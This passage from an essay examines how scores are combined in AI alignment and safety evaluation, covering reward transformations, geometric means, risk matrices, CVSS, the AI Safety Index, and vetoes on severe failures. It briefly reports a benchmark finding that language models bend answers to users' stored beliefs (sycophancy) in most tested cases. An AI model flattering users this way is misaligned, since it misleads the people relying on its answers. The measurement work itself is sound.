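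Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed changing the scores before adding them. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and call an answer good on some property if people would prefer it to the reference. If r is the answer's reward and r₀ is the reference's, the transformed reward is

u = ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀))),

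which is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Subtracting r₀ also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgments of the two properties are independent, this product is the probability that the answer is good on both.

Their example has one answer that is fairly good on two properties and another that is excellent on one but mediocre on the other.

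| | Probability good on A | Probability good on B | Sum of raw rewards, relative to the reference | Probability good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided answer | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them wouldn't favour either answer. Training on the transformed sum would multiply the odds of the balanced answer by about 1.8.

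Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because a person who misreads an answer may wrongly judge it both unhelpful and harmful. With two properties, this matters little here. However the judgments are related, the chance of being good on both is between 80% and 90% for the balanced answer and between 44% and 45% for the lopsided one. With ten properties at 90% each, independence gives a 35% chance of being good on all ten, but the true chance could be anything from 0% to 90%.

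The transformation also doesn't remove the need for weights. Once an answer is clearly better than the reference, further improvement adds almost nothing, so a lower reference for helpfulness shifts training towards harmlessness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference works like a weight.

In their experiments, the transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. An answer counted as a success if it beat the original model's typical answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This criterion is close to what the transformation is designed to achieve, so the result shows that the method works as intended but doesn't show that requiring both is the right goal.

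Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow an idea from economics, where a loaf of bread is worth far more to someone starving than to someone well fed. They set a threshold τ for a reward r and replace the reward with

ln(r − τ + 1) above the threshold, and

β(r − τ) at or below it.

After trying several settings, they chose τ = 0 and β = 2 and transformed only the harmlessness reward. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harmlessness of −1, and another has 1 for both. Both raw sums are 2. The transformed sums are 3 − 2 = 1 and 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69, so the safer answer scores higher. The transformation is still weaker than a hard limit on harm, because a helpfulness of 4 would put the first answer ahead.

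An LLM judge compared a model trained this way with one trained on the raw sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the new model's answers 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. The threshold is hard to interpret, though, because a reward of 0 can mean different things for different prompts. When Wang and colleagues used 0 as the reference for every prompt in a helpfulness task, their results were worse than with no transformation.

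### Geometric means

We can also multiply the scores. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, and it gives √(5 × 2) = 3.16 for answer X and √(3 × 3) = 3 for answer Y. If we triple the harmlessness scores, these become 5.48 and 5.20, so X still scores higher. Changing the unit of one criterion multiplies every answer's geometric mean by the same factor, so the criteria don't need comparable units.

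Geometric means do need true zeros. If we lower both harmlessness scores by one point, X gets √(5 × 1) = 2.24 and Y gets √(3 × 2) = 2.45, so Y now ranks above X. Nobody has established what zero would mean on a form that runs from 1 to 5, so the geometric mean gives an arbitrary result there. Sums don't need a true zero, but unlike geometric means, they need comparable units. The geometric mean also doesn't work with negative numbers, which rules out raw reward-model scores and HealthBench's individual scores.

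Probabilities do have a true zero, so Wang and colleagues can multiply them. Multiplying still involves weights, which are the powers that a weighted geometric mean raises each score to. They determine how large a percentage gain on one criterion makes up for a given percentage loss on another. With equal powers, doubling one score makes up for halving another, and choosing equal powers is as much a moral judgment as choosing any other trade-off.

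### A weighted sum as a policy

A developer can defend a weighted sum as a decision rule rather than a measurement. The organisers of a decathlon decide how many points a long jump earns, and people don't generally accuse them of mismeasuring athletic ability. Similarly, a company can decide to release whichever model has the highest total on its rubric. The weights express the company's priorities, so no fact about harm or helpfulness could make them false.

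This is a good defence of some claims. The company can say that model A scored higher than model B on its published index, that A met criteria worth 70% of the points, or that it chose A because of its stated priorities. It can't say on this basis that A is 10% safer, that A improved more this year than last year, or that someone with other priorities should prefer A. Those claims are about something other than the index, so the company would need evidence that the index measures it.

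People can still criticise a sum that is called a policy, since its weights may not express the priorities of those who chose them. A rubric might let showing the steps of a calculation make up for recommending a risky dose, which few doctors would accept. Someone who sets equal weights and then normalises the scores may not know what trade-offs they have adopted. Designers can check the weights by finding pairs of answers with equal totals and asking whether they are indifferent between them. This check matters more when the total is a training reward, because training can produce answers that reveal a trade-off nobody intended.

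### Checking other weights

People who disagree about the weights may still agree about the result. For X and Y, they need only agree on whether one harmlessness point is worth more or less than two helpfulness points. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* lists sensitivity analysis, which tests whether different weights would change the result, as a standard step. If one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on one, no positive weights can reverse the order, but *Multi-criteria analysis* notes that this is rare in practice.

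Dias and colleagues recommend looking for conclusions that hold for every acceptable set of weights, for instance when people can agree only on the order of the weights. Suppose there are three criteria, with w₁ at least as large as w₂ and w₂ at least as large as w₃. Let D₁ be one answer's lead on the first criterion, D₂ its combined lead on the first two, and D₃ its combined lead on all three. Its lead in the weighted sum is

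(w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + w₃D₃.

None of the terms in w can be negative, so if none of the Ds is negative either, the answer can't lose under any weights in that order. Leads of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 pass this test because the running totals are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Leads of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4 fail it because the second running total is −0.1. An answer with these leads wins with equal weights but loses if the first two criteria split all the weight equally. The test still requires an interval scale for each criterion.

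Some developers already check whether changing the weights changes how models rank. In *DV-World*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give equal weight to a rubric score and a measure of numerical accuracy when they test AI systems that make charts. They report that the ranking of models stayed stable when they varied this weight.

Varying the weights doesn't test the choice of criteria, though. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined 30 Korean essays that three readers scored on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. Essays by language models averaged 18.35 points more than essays by students, and the models stayed ahead under the other weightings Park and Han tried. But spelling and a suitable formal style accounted for 44.7% of the gap, and the students had the highest or joint highest averages for both creativity criteria and for natural phrasing. A rubric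 with more creativity criteria might have given a different result.

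## Severity times probability, and harms that no benefit offsets

Risk assessors often score a possible harm by multiplying its severity by its probability. Suppose one failure of an AI system has severity 10 and a probability of 0.1, and another has severity 4 and a probability of 0.3. The products are 1.0 and 1.2, so the milder failure looks like the bigger risk.

This multiplication is a shortened way of taking an average. If a harm of severity s happens with probability p, and nothing bad happens otherwise, the expected badness is

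p × s + (1 − p) × s₀,

where s₀ is the number that stands for "no harm" on the severity scale. Leaving out the second term is safe only if s₀ is 0. Suppose "no harm" really sits at 2. Measured from there, the severities are 8 and 2 and the products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the more severe failure is now the bigger risk. The full formula puts them in the same order, at 2.8 and 2.6.

An interval scale of severity is therefore enough for the full formula, but the short formula needs a scale with a true zero. Using the short formula without one matters only when the probabilities differ, because otherwise the terms it leaves out are equal.

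A true zero isn't enough either. If the actual severities are the squares of the ratings, they are 100 and 16, and the expected badness is 10 for the severe failure and 4.8 for the mild one. Severities derived from choices between gambles avoid this problem because they are constructed so that their averages match those choices, which isn't guaranteed for ratings on a form.

### Risk matrices and risk priority numbers

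A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, often with five levels of each. Many organisations number the levels and multiply the two numbers to score a hazard. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several ways to number the same five labels, and the choice can determine which hazard scores higher.

| Numbers for "very low" to "very high" | Very high severity, very low likelihood | Low severity, medium likelihood |
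|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The doubling numbers are sometimes the most sensible choice. They put the products in the right order if each step up either scale multiplies the real quantity by the same factor. Adding the plain ranks then also gives the right order, with 5 + 1 = 6 for one hazard and 2 + 3 = 5 for the other, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. Carmakers do something similar when they add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, which Krisper describes as logarithmic scales. He objects that exposure in their method can mean either how often a situation occurs or how long it lasts. Switching between the two can change a hazard's safety level, and he says a difference of one level can halve the cost of development.

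Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis calculate a risk priority number by multiplying a severity rank from 1 to 10 by ranks for how often a fault occurs and how hard it is to detect. Krisper objects that the severity ranks combine different kinds of effect, from annoyances to safety failures, and that being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. The objection about detection is weaker than it seems, because if inspectors catch half of all faults before anyone gets hurt, the expected harm falls by half. The chance of missing a fault therefore belongs in the product, but a detection rank of 5 doesn't mean that chance is 0.5.

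Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices have problems beyond the choice of numbers. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). It can also rate the smaller risk higher, and when more severe hazards are less frequent, it can do worse than random guessing.

A matrix can be worse than random. Suppose we measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and call anything above 0.5 "high". A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both, so it gets the lowest rating. A hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 is high on one, so it gets a medium rating. But the first hazard has the greater expected harm, 0.14 compared with 0.09. If probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard, as they do for these two, then every hazard with the lowest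 rating has a greater expected harm than any hazard with a medium rating.

Krisper repeats an example of Cox's about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the ten-pound leak would get a higher severity rating and so a higher overall risk. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel. The top frequency category is so broad that it covers both leaks, even though one happens 840 times as often as the other. The example assumes that harm is proportional to total fuel spilled. If the ground can absorb an ounce at a time but not ten pounds, the standard's ranking may be right.

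Krisper concludes that people should replace risk matrices with estimates of probabilities and losses, while Cox recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgments behind them. Krisper's advice is good for fuel leaks, where both quantities have units. For moral harms, someone would still have to construct a severity scale, and writing down precise numbers doesn't create one. But even a rough range for the probability is better than a rank, because later events can show that the range was wrong.

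### What changed in software vulnerability scores

People in computer security have long argued publicly about this kind of arithmetic. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and many organisations use it to decide which to fix first. In version 3, an analyst chose a category on each of eight questions, and a formula turned the categories into numbers. An attack over the internet counted as 0.85 and one from a neighbouring network as 0.62. The formula used the same two values for attacks that needed no help from a user (0.85) and attacks that did (0.62).

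Jonathan Spring and four colleagues criticised the Common Vulnerability Scoring System in a 2018 white paper and a 2021 article. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, summarise the objections. The categories are only ordered, and nobody had justified either the numbers assigned to them or the formula that combines those numbers. Spring and his colleagues compared the result to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The numbers also fix how much unrelated factors count relative to each other, such as confidentiality and the difficulty of an attack.

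Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but they argue that it is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. They would then judge the formula by whether its ranking matches expert opinion, whatever arithmetic it uses. To test this match, they asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 types of flaw, which covered 90% of the flaws in the American national database. The experts said which flaw was more severe and whether it was much more severe. The researchers combined the answers by a voting procedure and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that fitted the combined answers. The official scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

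This is good evidence that the formula ranked common flaws roughly as its maintainers would, but not that the gap between 4 and 6 equals the gap between 6 and 8. Many sets of scores fit the experts' answers, and the researchers deliberately chose one close to CVSS. The 66 types are also a small part of the 2,592 the system allowed, and nobody had formally tested the rest.

FIRST, the association of security teams that owns CVSS, took a different approach in version 4. According to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts which groups were more severe. They ranked the groups with the Elo method for rating chess players, which is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between two groups' Elo ratings predicts how often an expert would call one more severe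 than the other.

The ranking in version 4 therefore has a much better foundation. The published scores still don't measure differences, because the designers kept the old boundaries between severity bands and fitted the groups into the scores available in each. The "critical" band has 11 scores, from 9.0 to 10.0, and the "low" band has 39, so a tenth of a point can mean different things in different bands. Five members of the group chose where in the ranking each band should begin, and the designers averaged those ranking positions.

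FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) also retains some arithmetic on ordered categories within the groups. It adjusts a score by counting how many steps its answers are from the worst ones in its group, and it treats every step on a question as equal. The resulting error is limited because the designers intended these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the ranking.

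FIRST also warns that the basic score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. A severe flaw that no one exploits may cause less harm than a moderate one that criminals use every day. Users can add information about threats and their own systems, which brings the score closer to a measure of risk, but the result isn't an expected loss.

CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from the coordination centre where Spring worked, uses tables to convert the answers directly into a label such as "high" or "critical", without a numerical score. The labels match those from the official calculator. Anyone who only needs to know which flaws are critical can therefore use the labels alone, which also prevents the mistake of averaging scores.

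### Published scores for AI safety

The *AI Safety Index* grades AI companies on their safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the summer 2026 edition. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the final grades are averages of the reviewers' assessments.

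Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) converts letter grades to numbers so that it can average them. It follows the scale used by American universities, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A− is 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. On the usual university scale a D− is 0.7, so the step from F to D− is about twice as large as any other. Perhaps it should be, since having a poor safety plan may be much better than having none, but the convention comes from grading students.

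Some of the index's rankings don't depend on these numbers. One company has the highest or joint highest grade in all six domains, so it would have the highest average under any numbers that kept the letters in order and any positive weights for the domains. In other comparisons, such as the one between these two companies, each company has a higher grade than the other in at least one domain, so their order can depend on the numbers and weights.

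| Domain | One company | Another company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D− | C− |
| Safety frameworks | C− | D− |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |

With the usual numbers and equal weights, the averages are 1.05 and 0.57. The order would reverse if current harms had more than about 44% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally. Few people would give one domain that much weight, so this ranking is fairly safe, but someone who cared only about harm AI is already doing could reasonably reject it.

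That defence doesn't apply to ratios of the overall scores. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), one company scored 2.08 and another 1.02. It would be wrong to call the higher scorer twice as safe, because an F counts as 0 but doesn't mean a complete absence of safety. If every grade were worth one point more, the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. Two decimal places also suggest more precision than letter grades from a handful of reviewers can provide.

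The index grades what companies do and disclose. It doesn't multiply the severity of harms by their likelihood, so it can support a claim that reviewers thought one company's practices were better, but not a claim that its models will do less harm. An average can also hide a low grade in the domain that matters most. In 2026, no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, but the highest-graded company got a B+ for information sharing, and raising the information sharing grade increases the average as much as raising the existential safety grade by the same amount.

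Other safety tests use a threshold instead of an average. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models that had stored facts about their users. An LLM judge rated each response from 1 to 5 for how badly the model had misused those facts, and the researchers counted a 3 or higher as a failure. The median failure rate was 53% for bringing facts into unrelated conversations and 97% for sycophancy, which here means bending an answer to suit the user's stored beliefs.

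A failure rate has a true zero, so we can meaningfully say that one model fails this test twice as often as another. Like any share of ratings above a threshold, it depends only on the order of the ratings. But it counts a response rated 5 the same as one rated 3, so a model with fewer failures could still have more of the worst ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find situations in which models were likely to fail. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it means the 97% failure rate isn't the chance of sycophancy in an ordinary conversation, so we can't multiply it by a severity to get expected harm. To estimate expected harm, someone would have to sample ordinary conversations and measure how often models failed and how bad the failures were.

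The researchers also checked whether models used stored facts when they should, and reported those results separately from the failure rates. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using facts that helped. Because the results aren't combined into one score, anyone who has to pick one model must decide how much weight to give each measure.

### Whether enough small harms outweigh a large one

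Anyone who gives each harm a finite number and adds them up accepts the Archimedean condition, which says that enough small harms outweigh any large one. If a mild headache is rated 1 and a day of torture is rated 10 million, then 11 million headaches are worse than the torture. Giving torture a larger number only means that it takes more headaches to outweigh it.

Many people find it incredible that enough cases of mild discomfort could be worse than one case of extreme suffering. Some philosophers hold that extreme suffering has lexical priority over mild discomfort, meaning that no amount of discomfort can be worse than one case of extreme suffering. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letters only when their first letters are the same.

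A common objection is that we can't imagine very large numbers, so we underestimate how bad a billion headaches would be. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, answers that we can't imagine torture either, and that people who feel fine may underestimate extreme suffering by more than they underestimate large numbers. He adds that the relevant experiments ask people to help larger or smaller groups with the same problem, so they don't show that people make mistakes when comparing very different intensities of suffering. This reply seems right, but it gives us a reason to distrust our intuitions about both large numbers and extreme suffering, not a reason to accept lexical priority.

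Vinding also compares mild discomfort to ugly art. Someone might think that ugly art is bad in itself and still deny that any amount of it could be as bad as extreme suffering. It would be odd to attribute this view to a failure to imagine enough ugly art. He suggests that mild discomfort might likewise differ in kind from extreme suffering.

A smooth series of pains connects a headache to torture, but no similar series connects ugly art to torture, which is a problem for the comparison. The sequence argument relies on this series. Suppose we divide pains into 20 levels, from a mild headache at level 1 to torture at level 20, so that neighbouring levels are barely distinguishable. It seems worse for ten people to suffer at level 19 than for one person to suffer at level 20, and worse for a hundred to suffer at level 18 than for ten to suffer at level 19. After 19 such steps, we reach 10¹⁹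 people with mild headaches. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the headaches are worse than the torture.

Making each group a thousand times as large as the last, instead of ten times, wouldn't help a defender of lexical priority. Suppose we can compare every pair of groups, and a group is worse off if each person in it is worse off. Then if no number of headaches can outweigh torture, some step must fail however large we make the groups. This means there must be some pain that leaves one person worse off than any number of people suffering a barely milder pain.

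A defender can accept such a break and try to explain it by saying that perhaps pain at some point becomes unbearable, so that the person would agree to anything to make it stop. But if that point is vague or varies from person to person, it is an awkward place for an infinite difference in badness. A defender could instead deny transitivity, which Nebel notes has been questioned by the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, or say that some of the groups can't be compared. In either case, single numbers can't represent which outcomes are worse. I think the sequence argument makes lexical priority between pains hard to defend, but it has much less force where harms really differ in kind.

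Risk creates a separate problem for lexical priority. Someone with a headache who drives to a pharmacy accepts a tiny chance of a crash that leaves another person in agony. If agony is lexically worse than a headache, no number of cured headaches could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Expected utility theory rules out lexical priority because the theory requires some chance of the worst outcome to be small enough to be worth taking.

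Vinding points out that uncertainty also brings back trade-offs. Suppose each case that looks like mild discomfort has a one-in-a-million chance of being extreme suffering. Two million such cases contain two cases of extreme suffering on average, so they are worse than a single case that is certainly extreme. A believer in lexical priority can therefore agree, in practice, that enough apparently small harms outweigh a large one. The probabilities set the exchange rate, so nobody has to say how many headaches equal torture. But the decision then depends entirely on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate.

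### Vetoes, limits and ordered scores

Developers who don't want benefits to offset grave harms have several alternatives to a single sum. Suppose a company has tested three language models and wants to release one.

| Model | Severe failures per million answers | Minor failures per million answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 40,000 | 70 |
| Q | 3 | 5,000 | 85 |
| R | 30 | 2,000 | 95 |

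A veto rejects any option that crosses a line. To apply one, the company needs a single ordinal cut-off between severe failures and the rest, and raters who put that cut-off in the same place. It doesn't need equal steps between ratings, a zero point or a common unit for harm and helpfulness.

A veto on any severe failure would reject all three models, which is typical because almost anything useful has some chance of causing serious harm. The company can instead set a limit, such as 10 severe failures per million answers, which rejects R. It can then choose Q, the most helpful of the remaining models, using only the order of the helpfulness scores. If helpfulness were an average over many answers, the company would need an interval scale for it.

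Choosing the best option within a limit is a simple case of constrained optimisation. If the company limits the average harm rating instead of the rate of severe failures, it needs an interval scale of harm as well, and many trivial improvements can then offset a disaster. A limit on severe failures also implies a marginal exchange rate between helpfulness and those failures. If raising the limit from 10 to 30 would let the company release R and gain 10 points of helpfulness, keeping it at 10 means giving up those points to avoid 27 severe failures per million answers.

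Limiting the rate of severe failures also doesn't limit their total number. A rate of ten per million answers, which may sound acceptable, would produce 10,000 severe failures in a billion answers. Limiting the total requires a count of severe failures and an estimate of how many people will use the model. It requires a scale of severity only if some severe failures are much worse than others.

An ordered vector keeps harms as a list of scores instead of a sum. The company compares severe failures first, and minor ones only to break a tie. To choose between these three models, it needs only to rank them on each item in the list, with no exchange rate between items. To add up the harms from several models, it would also need a scale for each item on which addition made sense.

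Under the ordered list, the company would choose P because it has 2 serious failures per million answers and Q has 3, even though P has 35,000 more minor failures per million. The company would need to test roughly 20 million answers from each model to tell rates of 2 and 3 per million apart with reasonable confidence. With fewer, chance could easily decide the comparison, and the minor failures would rarely count, because they matter only when the serious failure rates are exactly tied.

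The company could treat close scores as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose a difference of one severe failure counts as a tie, and models with 1, 2 and 3 severe failures have progressively fewer minor ones. The model with 2 beats the model with 1 on minor failures, and the model with 3 beats the model with 2 for the same reason, but the model with 1 beats the model with 3 on severe failures. Fixed bands, such as "0 to 4" and "5 to 9", avoid the cycle, but they make the difference between 4 and 5 decisive and ignore the difference between 5 and 9.

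Comparing weighted sums of harms requires only a rough exchange rate between severe and minor failures here. Q has the smallest total if one severe failure is as bad as between about 111 and 35,000 minor ones. Below that range R has the smallest total, and above it P does. People who couldn't agree on an exchange rate to within a factor of 100 might still agree to release Q, though they would need to accept that severe failures can be added by counting them, and that minor ones can too.

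A company can also adopt a veto without believing that any harm is infinitely bad. It may doubt its own estimates of rare disasters, or worry that employees under pressure will find benefits large enough to justify anything. These are good reasons for a fixed rule, and they don't depend on the dispute about headaches and torture. But they support the rule as a policy, and someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.
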